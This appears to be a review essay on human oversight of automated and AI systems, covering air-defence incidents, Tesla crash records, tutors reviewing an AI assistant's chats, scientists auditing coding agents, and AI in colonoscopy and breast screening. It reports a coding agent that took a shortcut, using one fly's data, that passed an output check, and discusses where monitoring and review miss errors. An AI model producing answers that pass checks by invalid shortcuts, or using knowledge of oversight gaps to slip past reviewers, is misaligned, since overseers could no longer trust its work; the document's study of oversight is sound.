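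The Navy did the opposite with Aegis. It assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar contact and warned them that parts of the system could fail. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending.

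The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier. Under that pressure, the crew misread or missed correct information and replaced the system's right answer with a wrong one. The catch rate was irrelevant in this case because the system had made no error to catch.

These incidents show that an organization can weaken oversight without changing the machine or its controls, by telling operators to trust the machine and giving them training that doesn't prepare them to question it. The incidents can't establish whether the Army or the Navy had the safer policy, because only a few disasters are known under each policy in decades of service, and a land battery defending against ballistic missiles has a different job from a ship in a crowded shipping lane.

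### The errors that people caught

Accident reports leave out most of the errors that people caught in time. If a record contains *C* accidents and the catch rate is *d*, the number of dangerous errors behind them is

C / (1 − d)

Suppose for simplicity that each of Tesla's 467 relevant crashes began with an Autopilot error that the driver failed to catch. If drivers caught half of such errors, Autopilot made 934. If they caught 99.9%, it made 467,000. In the first case, a better interface could prevent many crashes by helping drivers catch more errors. In the second, drivers would already be doing about as well as anyone could expect, so Tesla would have to improve Autopilot's driving. The crash count is the same in both cases, so Tesla cannot tell from it whether to work on the interface or on Autopilot's driving.

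This selection also affects the finding that most drivers braked late or not at all, because drivers who braked in time mostly avoided a crash and so never entered NHTSA's files. The finding explains how these crashes happened, but it does not show that most drivers using Autopilot were inattentive.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about the crashes. Air defence has a similar gap, because no comparable public count exists of the times a Patriot operator correctly refused to fire.

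Waymo's simulations partly solve this problem by estimating what would have happened if the operator had not stepped in. An AI developer could similarly take the commands that users refuse, run them on an isolated copy of the users' files, and count how many cause damage.

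## Studies of people who oversee AI at work

Laboratory sessions end before oversight becomes routine. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at a German university through a three-month statistics course. The 159 students discussed their weekly exercises with an AI learning assistant. The tutors, who also taught classes and graded exercises, read anonymised logs of these chats afterwards and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

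Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, or 40 for the group. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the course, and the tutors skipped most of them, so they could not catch any errors in those.

One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings. The team also held workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. After the first workshop, the team redesigned the interface to address the tutors' complaints, and the tutors used the new version for about the last three weeks.

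### What a new interface changed for the tutors

The tutors mainly complained that the work was repetitive and cut them off from students and each other, and that they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. They found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they worked. The researchers made six changes.

| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by features such as length | Tutors valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
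| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat with a comment for the others | It gave them a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Kept a chat for another time | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise hard cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Sent a message to the anonymous student | Useful for correcting specific mistakes, but students could not reply |
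| Revised assistant | Changed the assistant's instructions once, based on tutors' comments | Tutors wanted this to happen continually |

The filter was one of the two most valued changes. Tutors used it to find the chats that interested them most, which may not be the ones with the most errors. So although the filter makes the work more bearable, it could also lower the catch rate. The study did not measure this effect.

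After the interface was redesigned, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, but in the final workshop the tutors still did not know whether their reviews improved the assistant. No interface could have resolved this doubt, because the researchers had used the tutors' comments to change the assistant only once. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students.

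The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show where reviewers disagree, but someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. Until someone does, what counts as an error depends on who is judging, as it did with Turan's simulated reviewers. Training would have the same problem, because a developer can't tell from contradictory comments which behavior to reward.

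Some tutors enjoyed the reviews because they learned from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues see a risk in building on this, because an overseer who learns the subject from the system may become less able to judge the system independently.

Eight tutors are enough to show that these problems can arise in real work, but not to estimate how common they are. The researchers did not count the errors that tutors caught or missed, so they cannot say whether the new interface made oversight more effective. They also changed the assistant and the interface in the same week, near the end of term, when the tutors' other work was probably getting heavier. The findings on invisible effects and missing standards probably apply to other jobs in which people review chat logs afterward. The finding that the workload was tolerable is less likely to apply to someone who reviews chats all day.

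### Scientists checking an agent's methods

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh look at people with more expertise and more time. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team turns ordinary research tasks into repeatable tests for agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then reviews the results and logs. Passi and Singh observed the team's discussions and describe a case for each of three ways to oversee an agent.

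The first is auditing the work afterwards. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of the output. But when the scientists reviewed its steps, they found that it had used only one fly, which happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

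The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with other flies, so it is a silent defect even though the number was right. The scientists found it by reading the steps, but logs can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The scientists could perhaps have read less if they had included test data in which one fly moves very differently from the rest. The shortcut would then have given a visibly wrong result.

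For live monitoring, Passi and Singh recommend showing users a few signs that something has gone wrong instead of a complete feed. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, showed them a graph of a fly's left and right front legs. When the fly walks, one line should rise as the other falls, so a glance reveals some mistakes in the data, but not all. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible. Ryo was explaining how to check an analysis, not supervising an agent as it ran, so this case is weak evidence about live monitoring.

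Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The scientists disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. With a short prompt, the agent has to work out the method itself and may get it wrong. A very detailed prompt requires the user to do much of the work in advance, and the team's supervisor worried that such a prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

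Passi and Singh conclude that a human in the loop can step in usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies tend to provide pause buttons or confirmation prompts because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh ask developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They ask employers to give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent, and to secure access to records before anything goes wrong.

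The fly case supports this argument well, since a person who saw only the final numbers would have approved them. But Passi and Singh report no error or detection rates and did not test their recommendations. They also argue that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always fail sometimes. That does not follow, since an agent that fails rarely enough can do better alone than a worse agent with a person checking it. Most users have less time and expertise than this team, whose job was to look for problems, so they would probably catch fewer failures.

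### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

Hospitals can count outcomes that an individual overseer never sees. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the system before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to see.

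Colonoscopy offers a way to measure how well doctors themselves perform. During the examination, a doctor checks the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The AI was switched on only on some dates, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

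| | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Bainbridge predicted this kind of loss, but three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but become less attentive when no marks appeared. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of the AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it.

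In the last row of the table, the detection rate with AI was higher than the rate without it in the same months. But it was lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the unaided group already depend on it.

A less worrying possibility is that something else reduced detection on days both with and without AI. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, detection on AI days should have stayed at 28% or risen. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors or different patients might explain part of the fall. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove it, but the researchers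 had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about this result. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, 0.063 against 0.062. Advanced adenomas are the more dangerous kind, but they are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a real change.

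van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offer a more favorable interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practice that part less and can give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In a reply published alongside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for better-controlled trials.

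A larger study has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) 5 mm or larger.

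| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors' results after removal are hard to interpret. They had many more months of practice by then, which could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a modest loss remains possible.

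Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. Skill loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for the doctors, but less so for patients in an ordinary hospital, where staff keep using the AI and only occasionally work without it. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though practice over that time could again have offset a loss.

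The harm from losing skill depends on how often people have to work without the AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI marks 85% of growths, a doctor working alone finds 70%, and their misses are independent. Together they find 95.5%. If the doctor's own rate drops by a fifth, to 56%, the pair still finds 93.4%. The loss is about 2 percentage points when the doctor has the AI and 14 when the doctor works alone.

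This probably understates the harm when the AI is on, because people may look less carefully at whatever the AI has not marked. Sánchez describes an experiment with ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they found 71% when they read unaided but only 39% when they read with the AI.

Even an interface that shows uncertainty more clearly can't give people practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Such practice takes staff time, and in live work doctors may have to examine some patients without a helpful tool, so simulation seems better where it is realistic enough.

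### Deciding who reads each scan

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial tested using an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan. The AI also marks suspicious areas, according to Lund University. This approach resembles having an AI send its uncertain answers to people, except that at least one radiologist still reads every scan.

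Researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this system and 52,872 to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports. The latest results, published in January 2026 by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, concern interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues define these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are the closest thing in screening to a count of missed errors. Sánchez brings the trial's results together:

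| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Having one reader instead of two halves the work on a scan, so if that was the only saving, about 88% of scans had a single reader. The trial shows that an organization can cut human review substantially without letting more errors through, as long as it can tell which cases merit a second look. The trial showed this for rare errors, since fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer found either at screening or in the interval afterwards.

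The interval cancer result shows only that the AI system was not meaningfully worse than double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with the AI system could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. There were fewer invasive interval cancers with the AI system (75 against 89), but the trial was not designed to test that difference.

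The published rates imply that the AI system found about 75 more cancers at screening, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Many of the additional cancers would therefore not have surfaced before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. Every additional cancer found at screening also raises the sensitivity figures, even if it is harmless.

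MASAI tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from reassigning the readers and how much from pointing out suspicious areas. A third group, in which two radiologists read every scan with the marks, would help separate these effects.

Results from one national programme with one AI system are a narrow basis for predictions elsewhere, even with more than 100,000 women. A programme that already uses one reader per scan has no second reading to save. The method also needs a score that is low when a second reader would add little, but models' confidence did not predict their mistakes on questions about deception. In screening, a missed cancer often becomes apparent within two years, so the programme can check whether it is using the scores to assign the right number of readers to each scan. An organization that uses risk scores to decide which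 of an agent's actions people review may get no such feedback.

The reported MASAI results don't show how well the radiologists would read scans without AI after using it for a year or two. A screening programme could find out by regularly testing its radiologists on old scans with known outcomes and no AI marks. It could then see whether their own skill was declining while their results with AI still looked good.
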